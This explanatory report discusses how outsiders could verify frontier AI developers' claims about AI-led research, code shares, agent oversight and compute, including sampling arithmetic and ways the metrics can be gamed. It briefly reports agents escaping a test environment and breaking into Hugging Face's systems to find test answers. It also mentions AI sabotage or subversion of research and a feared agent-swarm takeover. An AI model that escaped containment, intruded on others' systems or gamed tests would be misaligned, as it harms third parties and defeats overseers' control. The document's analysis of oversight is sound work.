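# Third-party verification of frontier AI development: checking claims about AI-led research, agent oversight and computing power

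## What outsiders are asked to believe about AI development

Third-party verification of frontier AI development means that people outside a company check its claims about how it builds its most capable AI models. Frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability. Outsiders have tested finished models for years. Since mid-2026, developers, their employees and lawmakers have proposed tracking the development process too: how much of the research AI does itself, how fast progress is, how closely people watch the AI systems at work inside the company, and where the computing power goes. Almost everything the public knows about this comes from the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the information they provide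 as patchy and voluntary.

### How developers build a model, and what a test of it leaves out

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of how AI models are developed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The developer then draws out particular abilities, for instance by finetuning, which is further training on chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. In Pachocki's view, new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and nobody can predict which ones will appear.

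AI research here means AI research and development, which is all the work that goes into making the next model. It includes writing code, keeping the machines running, thinking of changes to the training method, testing them in small experiments and deciding which to include in the next big training run. Part of this work is now done by agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as code, files and the internet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that its systems can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

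Testing a finished model reveals very little about how it was developed. Suppose two companies release models that get the same score on the same exam. The first company's model took a thousand engineers a year to build, while agents did most of the work on the second company's model in three months. The second company's next model will probably arrive much sooner than the first's, but the exam scores don't show that.

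CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a success rate of roughly 20% in 2024 and near the top of the scale fifteen months later. This is good evidence that models can do one part of a researcher's job, but it doesn't show whether any developer gives them that work or whether doing so speeds up the next model. Anthropic concludes that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can settle the matter, and CSET also judged existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research.

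Product tests also miss anything a company never releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One of the two models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the company's statement in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

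A company's internal figures also need careful interpretation. OpenAI warned that its counts of code and experiments probably rise faster than overall research progress, because research has many other bottlenecks.

### Report, opinion, audit and verification

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research in August. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised. How much an outsider should believe this figure depends on what kind of checking it has had, and people often confuse four kinds.

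A developer that reports on its own work makes the claim and chooses how fully to describe its method. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on an automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. A reader can criticise the method but cannot see the records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is also a self-report, with figures grouped under the inputs, process and outputs of research.

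An outside opinion is an expert's judgement of such a report. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, published one on 5 November, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. METR's opinion was well informed, because it had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data, but a second expert with the same material could reach a different judgement.

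An auditor has the narrower job of comparing what a company did with a written standard and saying whether it complied. For the 26% figure, an auditor would check whether Anthropic had applied the scale as the rules prescribe, to all the work the rules cover. Two competent auditors ought to reach the same answer. But a company can comply with a poor standard and still mislead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, about the risk reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write the requirement so that a reluctant company would find it hard to game.

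Verification goes further, because the outside party tests the claim against evidence that the developer does not fully control. To verify the 26% figure, an outside party might draw a random sample of tasks, interview the people who worked on them and rate the tasks again. For a claim about computing power, it might compare the developer's logs with its data centre's electricity use. False logs could satisfy an auditor who looked only at the developer's records, but they would be harder to reconcile with electricity meter readings.

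Reviews do not always fit one category. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a large amount of internal evidence, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR does not sell the models, but readers still cannot retrace the reasoning.

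The METR case also shows the three roles in verification. The developer makes the claim and holds most of the evidence, the verifier tests the claim, and the relying party acts on the result. Relying parties can include the public, governments, investors and rival developers, and their needs differ. A government may need grounds that would stand up in a dispute, while a rival mostly needs to know quickly. Rivals are also the parties a developer least wants to show its files. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a practical reason to use a third party, which can examine secrets that competitors may not see and report only the result.

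### How the proposals arose in 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the pressure back to the spring. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July.

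A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now.

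The open letter passed 1,200 signatures within about a day. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A rough count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Some senior leaders therefore signed, but most employees did not, and the signatories did not all agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

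In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of line with its developer's intentions, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

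Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls admitting evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

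Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold new capabilities back from release. An observer who watched only released products would then see a slowdown while development inside the companies continued as before. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

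On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measures of the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The company published its own initial figures and said that embedded evaluators would monitor measures of this kind. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes that other developers could produce the first of these measures from their own data, with a third party to validate it.

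On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that all developers report how well their models predict text. He also wanted them to agree on limits, based partly on that measure, that none would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI. He named neither a first limit nor a starting date, as Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he also did not say who would verify that the agreed safety milestone had been reached.

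### Would anyone slow down without it?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind, so it has reason to slow down only if its rivals do. But each rival would gain by promising restraint and carrying on in private, and outsiders couldn't tell, because finished models reveal so little about the work in progress. So no developer will accept a limit for long unless someone it trusts can check the others. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each does better still by cheating. Nolan reports experts' view that the companies want neutral, government-backed help to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

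Knowing that a rival has cheated helps only if exposure has consequences. Suppose that secret racing is worth *g* to a developer for every month it continues, that a verifier needs *d* months to expose it, and that the developer then loses *L*, through penalties or because its rivals start racing again. The developer ends up worse off for cheating only if *g* × *d* is smaller than *L*. An accurate check may therefore be useless if it takes a year in a field where a few months decide who leads, or if it is quick but exposure has no consequences.

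Some critics reject the premise that AI developers will not slow down alone. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whom The Next Web quotes. OpenAI did pause training of its own accord after the Hugging Face breach, so it is too strong to say that no developer will ever slow down alone. But pausing to repair its own security failure does not show that a company would give up its position for a year while others advance. Amodei himself wrote in his November sequel, which Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody should regard self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

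Other critics see no need to slow down, or think the drawbacks would be too great. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Some suspect the large developers of wanting rules that keep smaller competitors out. These are objections to a slowdown more than to checking companies' claims. The belief that AI research is speeding up only modestly is also a claim about what happens inside the companies, and it needs the same evidence.

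Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. If he is right, a verifier would have nothing firm to check. The proposals of 2026 have produced four kinds of claim. His objection may apply more to some than to others, and a different decision depends on each.

| Kind of claim | What the developer asserts | Decision it would inform |
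|---|---|---|
| AI-led share | In this fraction of our AI research, AI does most of the task while a human supervises | Whether to limit how far AI may take over the building of its successors |
| Acceleration | Our models are improving this many times faster than in a stated earlier period | Whether to slow down, and whether a developer has reached an agreed limit |
| Agent oversight | We monitor this share of what our agents do, and review it this quickly | Whether a developer may keep giving its agents the same freedom and access |
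| Compute allocation | This much of our computing power goes to AI research, and this much of that to safety | Whether a developer that promised to slow down, or to do more safety work, has done so |

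## Writing a claim so that it can be checked

A verifier can't test any of these claims until somebody has written down exactly what the claim covers. For example, two honest people with full access to a company's records could disagree about whether "AI writes most of our code" is true, because one counts everything an AI model wrote last month and the other counts only the code that reached the company's products. A specification, which is a short list of choices that the developer makes and publishes before anyone starts counting, prevents this.

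### Anthropic's 80%, part by part

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic claimed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Merged code has been added to the shared version that the rest of the company builds on. Anthropic explained in a footnote what it had counted, which few companies do. The table breaks the claim into the nine parts that a specification needs.

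| Part | Question to settle | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Which items have the claimed property? | Lines that an internal system attributes to Claude |
| Denominator | Out of what total? | All lines merged to production, including files that software generates automatically |
| Unit | What is one item? | A line of code |
| Scope | Which teams and which work? | Production code, without scripts and experimental code |
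| Period | Between which dates? | "As of May 2026", with no start date |
| Data source | Which records? | An attribution system that has gaps |
| Rater | Who or what classifies each item? | Anthropic's own software |
| Error range | How far off could the figure be? | None, though "more than 80%" is a lower bound |
| Next reading | When will the developer repeat the count? | No date |

The scope of the 80% figure deserves the most attention because it excludes experimental code, which is a large part of what researchers write. Anthropic's leaders have separately estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code when scripts and experiments are included. Neither figure separates AI research code from the rest of the company's software.

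A loosely scoped claim has already caused public confusion. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Some seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the 90% figure without that qualification. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, put the company-wide share of merged lines nearer 50%, based partly on private conversations with employees. It said the share would probably be closer to 90% if it included scripts that are run once and thrown away. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish a precise definition in an official document, and the later footnote mostly meets that request. The narrowest claims cover one person's work. In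 *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, gave the 100% figure for his own code.

Even with the scope fixed, other choices can change the share considerably. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 lines and the system attributes 800 of them to Claude. Every row below describes those same 1,000 lines, under assumptions invented for illustration.

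| Counting rule | Assumption | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|
| Count all merged lines | None | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Leave out generated files | 100 of the other 200 lines came from automatic tools | 800 of 900, or 89% |
| Count only lines that survive three months | Engineers delete half of Claude's lines and a tenth of the rest | 400 of 580, or 69% |
| Credit edited lines to the person who edited them | People rewrite a quarter of Claude's lines before merging | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |
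| Weight lines by their value | A line from Claude is worth a quarter of any other line | 200 of 400, or 50% |

Value is the hardest of these to settle because no company records what a line of code is worth. Deletions cause a different problem. If an engineer has Claude replace 1,000 clumsy lines with 100 good ones, the codebase improves, but Claude's contribution is only 100 lines when measured by merged lines and minus 900 when measured by net growth.

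A version of the claim that someone could prove wrong might read, with made-up numbers: "Of the lines that staff merged into production repositories from 1 to 31 May 2026, excluding generated files, Claude wrote 84%, according to our attribution system. An outside reviewer rechecked 800 random lines and estimated the true share at between 81% and 87%. We will repeat the count in August."

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

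Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The choice of baseline also matters, because the same article elsewhere compares current output with 2021–2025, and output had already begun to climb in 2025.

A verifier should ask how the two figures fit together. If output per engineer is eight times the old level and up to 20% of it isn't Claude's, the part that isn't Claude's could alone be 1.6 times what an engineer used to produce. That would be strange at a company where engineers now type so little themselves. Generated files and gaps in the attribution system could explain it, and a verifier could check whether they do from the company's records.

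How much faster does research go with eight times the code? Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, with which some colleagues disagree, worked this out using a standard economic model. Research output is the quantity of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the quantity of everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments) raised to the power 1 − β. Here β is the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, the researcher's output grows by

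*U* = *M*^β

If a researcher spends half their time on coding and *M* = 8, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation doesn't use Claude's 80% share. A company with that share could have the same total output as before or eight times as much.

Kwa points out that the eightfold rise in code counts against the rest of the job being a strict bottleneck. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, making code free could at most double the output of someone who used to spend half the day on it, and that person would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the code that matters most.

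All of this assumes that the new lines resemble the old ones and that researchers spend their time sensibly, which may not be true. In an earlier METR experiment, developers allowed to use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the eightfold rise is really about 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher falls to around 2. People may also be producing tools they would not have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess. Redwood Research was more sceptical in 2025, guessing that even a true 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

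Research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by about 1.8 times. The exponents are uncertain, but the overall speedup is clearly smaller than the productivity gain. Code review is another limit at Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude now produces it.

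### Google's two denominators

Google has published figures for longer than Anthropic has. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives around 30% for 2025. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. He described the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but didn't define the measure.

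Google engineers have shown how much the definition matters. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that suggests code as an engineer types. It divided the AI-suggested characters that engineers accepted by the total of accepted, typed and pasted characters, leaving out very large pastes. The result was 28.7% over four weeks in March 2025. Leaving all pasted text out of the denominator raised it to 70.6% for the same weeks. Together, these percentages imply that about 29 of every 100 characters came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

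The public figure of around 30% for 2025 is close to the lower result, which suggests that Google was counting pasted text. But Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* had earlier used a definition that excluded pasted text. Switching to that definition would by itself turn 30% into about 70%. Agents have surely taken on much more of the work since March 2025, so much of the rise to 75% may be real, but an outsider can't tell how much.

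Anthropic's 80% also doesn't put it ahead of Google's 75%. Anthropic counts lines merged to production. Google's engineers have counted characters in an editor, but nobody has said what the 75% counts. Google's figure also covers software across the whole company, and AI research is a small part of that.

Tabachnyk and colleagues call the code share a proxy for productivity, and they tried to measure productivity more directly. They compared about 36,000 developers who took up another AI editing tool during 2024 with 18,000 who didn't, adjusting for role, experience and earlier output. The adopters submitted 17.5% more finished changes per month. Developers chose whether to use the tool, so some of the difference may reflect who they were or what they were working on. Still, finished changes that have passed review are a much better measure of productivity than characters of code.

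### What else a developer could count

Code counts are popular because the records already exist. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen measures that reach further into the research process. Most of the authors did the work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. They sort the measures by how a developer would collect them:

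- Experiments on AI systems include benchmark tests, contests between human and AI teams, tests of whether the company's oversight would catch sabotage, tests for misbehaviour, and estimates of how much less compute a given result needs each year.
- Staff surveys cover how much AI helps people and how far it shapes major decisions.
- Records of daily work cover researchers' time, defects in what AI produces, and attempts by AI to subvert the research.
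- Company records cover headcount, the uses of compute, the split of spending, and the list of actions that AI may take without approval.

The paper assesses how feasible each measure is and how sensitive its results would be. The following five would reveal more than any outsider could learn from a product.

| Measure | What the developer would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
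| Capital share of research spending | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | High | Moderate |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, such as coding, reading or reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Defects in AI-made outputs | Errors in a random selection of code, analyses and logs, and when people found them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
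| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments, plant hidden flaws or manipulate results | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

The capital share is the easiest of these to measure, since accountants already separate wages from computing costs. It should rise as AI takes over people's work and spending shifts from wages to compute, but it also changes for other reasons. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on compute and $400 million on everything else, for a capital share of 60%. If chip prices rise by half, the same compute costs $900 million and the share rises to 69%, although AI does no more of the work than before.

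Time records measure the work more directly. Software, probably using AI, would classify what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code to instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss ideas that people have away from their screens, and it couldn't distinguish careful review from inattentive scrolling. Staff might also reasonably object to it.

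For high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to a company's existing approval form. The person signing off a training run would indicate whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. This is among the most revealing measures in the catalogue, because a company could automate nearly all its coding and still leave every important choice to people. But it depends on researchers admitting how much they relied on AI, and they have a reason to play this down to protect their reputations.

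A company that looks less hard for defects and subversion incidents finds fewer of them. A fall in recorded defects might mean better AI or more careless reviewers, so the paper recommends reporting defects separately for each level of human review, along with how long each one went unnoticed. Subversion incidents are even harder to count, since an AI system that is trying to deceive its developer may succeed, and an apparent act of sabotage may turn out to be a misunderstood instruction. A developer with excellent detection could easily report more incidents than a negligent rival, so the count means little without a separate test of how well the company's monitoring works.

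Benchmark results and staff surveys reveal little to competitors, but for four measures (high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the uses of compute and the capital share) Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Outside auditors could also see sensitive figures that the public does not. Industry totals would protect trade secrets and might be enough for a government that only wants to know how far automation has gone, but they couldn't be used to check whether a particular company had kept a promise.

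CSET drew up an overlapping list after a workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It starts with general abilities that AI would need before it could take over most research, such as finishing projects that take people months, coping with vague instructions and learning on the job. It then groups benchmarks into levels that rise from engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, which matter most for full automation.

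CSET's remaining indicators come from inside companies, and several have no close equivalent in the GovAI catalogue. One is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it sells. Another is the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. CSET would also compare the compute given to AI-designed and human-designed experiments, which would show how far managers trust AI to decide how an expensive resource is used. The GovAI catalogue has much more on whether people can still oversee the work.

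Better data may not settle where automation leads. CSET found that people who expected explosive progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain the same evidence. If AI takes over more tasks each year, the first group sees compounding growth, while the second sees the easy tasks running out. Chan and colleagues add that research might be almost entirely automated but still be held up by one human task. Automating that task could speed up the whole process while barely changing measures of automation.

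### Choosing among the measures

A good measure has to be valid, meaning that it changes when the thing of interest changes and not otherwise. Validity usually costs money. Counting merged code costs almost nothing, but the count is weak evidence about research. The most convincing test would be a controlled trial in which some researchers work without AI, but according to Kwa, METR couldn't run one because developers now dislike giving up their tools so much. Surveys are a cheap substitute, but they have a poor record. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

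If a rival or a regulator will compare two companies, their figures need to measure the same thing. Companies organise research differently, and even the two catalogues define AI research differently. CSET defines it as work that makes AI more capable, and includes the design and manufacture of better chips. Chan and colleagues explicitly include safety and security research. A company could report two different AI-led shares from the same records, depending on which definition it used. The capital share is easier to compare because tax rules already define research spending. A measure that tracks one company over time can use the company's own definition, provided that the definition doesn't change.

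When a measure is commercially sensitive, fewer people can see the result and catch mistakes. A slightly less accurate measure that the public can inspect may be better than a more accurate one that only two officials see. Accuracy may matter more for a promise between rivals, because a third party can check it in confidence.

The last test is how easily a company could improve the number without changing what it is supposed to measure. Once people have a reason to care about a number, they find ways to move it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A company could very easily raise its code share by asking the agents for longer code, or for more tests and tools that nobody needs. Redwood Research noted that staff can also raise it for more innocent reasons, by using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to try out their own product. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for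 how many lines they write, and an outsider with access to its performance reviews could check this.

A company may want to overstate how automated its research is to attract investment, or understate it to appear to comply with a legal limit. If a rule capped the share of research that AI may lead, a developer could have an employee approve a trivial step in each task and call the task human-led. Combining measures makes this harder. The approvals would carry the employee's name, but time records would show only a few seconds spent on each one, and defect records might show errors that anyone paying attention would have caught. A developer could still fake all three sets of records consistently, but that would take more work, and more people would know about it.

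### How many records to check

No verifier can re-examine every line or task, so an outside check usually means drawing a sample. The size depends on the question.

Suppose the aim is to estimate a share, such as the 26% of AI research that Anthropic said Claude led in August. For a share *p* and a margin of error *e*, the number of items needed at 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²

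With *p* = 0.26 and *e* = 0.03, this gives about 820. A verifier who rates 820 random tasks and finds that AI led 26% of them can say the true share is probably between 23% and 29%. Halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many tasks, or nearly 3,300. The size of the company hardly affects the number needed unless the sample is a large part of all its tasks.

Catching false records takes different arithmetic. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks turn up at least one is

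1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 gives a verifier about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The verifier needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance if only one record in a thousand is false. These figures assume that checkers recognise every false record they see. If they miss half, the verifier needs to check about 600 records instead of 300.

Both formulas also assume that the verifier picks each item at random and independently of the others. Picking 820 tasks from only 20 projects violates independence, because tasks within a project resemble each other. With 41 tasks per project and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the sample gives only as much information as about 164 independent tasks, and the margin grows from 3 points to nearly 7. Neither formula accounts for raters who apply the definition wrongly, and rating more tasks does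 not remove a rater's bias.

A more serious problem arises when the developer supplies the list from which the verifier draws its sample. Suppose that a tenth of all research tasks are missing from the list, and that AI led every one of them. If a perfect sample of the listed tasks shows that AI led 26%, the true share is 33%, and a larger sample would not reveal the difference. A developer that removes every false record before handing over the list will pass whether the verifier checks 300 records or 3,000.

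A verifier can prevent some of this by making the developer finalize the list before anyone draws the random numbers, so that the developer can't swap out awkward items afterwards. To find items missing from the start, the verifier needs records that the developer kept for another purpose, such as bills for computing time or the history of changes to the code. It can then pick work from those records and check whether that work is on the list.

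## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure directly how much of the company's AI research is led by AI. It is meant to cover all of that research, whereas counts of merged code cover only the work that ends up as code. Anthropic regards the index as a prototype, according to Mint. Its best-known result, that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, depends on how well an AI model can judge from office records who did what.

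### Epoch AI's scale

Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wrote in June 2026. They argued that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power, when they should be asking how close AI is to doing AI research itself. They wanted a list of all the tasks in AI research. Economists who study automation already have such a list for the whole US economy, called O\*NET, which covers about 1,000 jobs, but its task descriptions are too vague to help here. The first task it gives for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

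Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Epoch AI estimated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table paraphrases the scale and applies it to an invented example, dealing with an unstable training run.

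| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy but doesn't change how the work gets done | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human does most of the driving and reviews everything | AI plots the measurements that the engineer asks for, and the engineer finds the fault |
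| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI tests three explanations that the engineer has chosen, then writes the fix that the engineer decides on |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to find and fix the fault, then approves the fix it proposes |
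| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, fixes it and restarts the run, and the engineer reads about it later |

The line between AL3 and AL4 matters most for the 26%. It depends on who made the decisions along the way, and a written record may not show that. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and hopes that others will find better ways to make them.

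Anthropic also uses the scale to rate work that its own staff and agents have done, whereas Epoch AI's ratings are its authors' opinions of what current AI does for each kind of task. Anthropic's top level may be harder to reach. Epoch AI's AL5 allows a little human involvement. According to Mint, Anthropic describes AL5 as an AI system identifying a problem, working out what to do, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it without any human involvement. A task in which a person only glanced at the result could count as AL5 for Epoch AI and AL4 for Anthropic.

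### From Slack messages to 26%

Anthropic started with existing records, including Slack messages and other internal documents. It divided the work in them into tasks, had Claude rate each task on the scale, and combined the ratings into a share for each level. For instance, a researcher might ask an agent in Slack to find out which of two datasets trains a better model. The task should be rated AL4 if the agent designed and ran the comparison and the researcher only approved the result, or AL3 if the researcher chose each test.

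In February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, so more than 64% of the work was at AL3 and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of the work, which a reader could easily mistake for a separate 90%.

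According to Engadget, the chart goes back to August 2025, so nearly all of the rise came in the second half of the year it covers. Gradual improvement in AI could produce a rise this sudden. As agents slowly come to need less direction, many tasks can stay at AL3 for months and then cross into AL4 at about the same time. The figure could rise quickly again for the same reason, because a large share of the work is still at AL3.

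Press coverage of the index leaves out several details needed to interpret it, including how Anthropic weighted the tasks. Suppose Claude led 260 of 1,000 tasks. If each of those would have taken a person two hours, and each of the others eight, then Claude led 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the work measured in hours.

The measured share of AI-led work also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. Suppose a researcher chooses an experiment, and an agent then writes the code, runs it and plots the results. Counted as four tasks, the project is 75% AI-led, but someone who counted it as one task might rate it AL3, which would make the AI-led share zero.

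The AI-led share can also rise because the mix of work changes. Suppose staff did 1,000 tasks in February and AI led 10 of them, or 1%. By August, agents have become so cheap and convenient that staff also give them 340 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 350 of 1,340 tasks, or 26%, though it hasn't taken over any task that people used to do. Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem when shoppers change what they buy, and one solution is to track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Anthropic could do the same by reporting how the AI-led share changes within each of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks.

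Some work, such as a conversation in a corridor, leaves no record. If AI led 26% of the recorded work, but the records cover only 80% of all the work and AI led none of the rest, then AI led about 21% overall. Records can also miss work done by AI. A METR researcher estimated how much time coding agents were saving seven of METR's technical staff, but had transcripts only from Claude Code, not from the other coding agents and chatbots that staff used (METR, 2026).

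That researcher also found that when an agent starts a session with another agent, the opening message can look just like one a person typed. A task counts as AL4 only if a human asked for it and supervised it, so a rater that thinks a person wrote the agent's request will put autonomous work at AL4. This makes it harder to be sure that nothing reached AL5.

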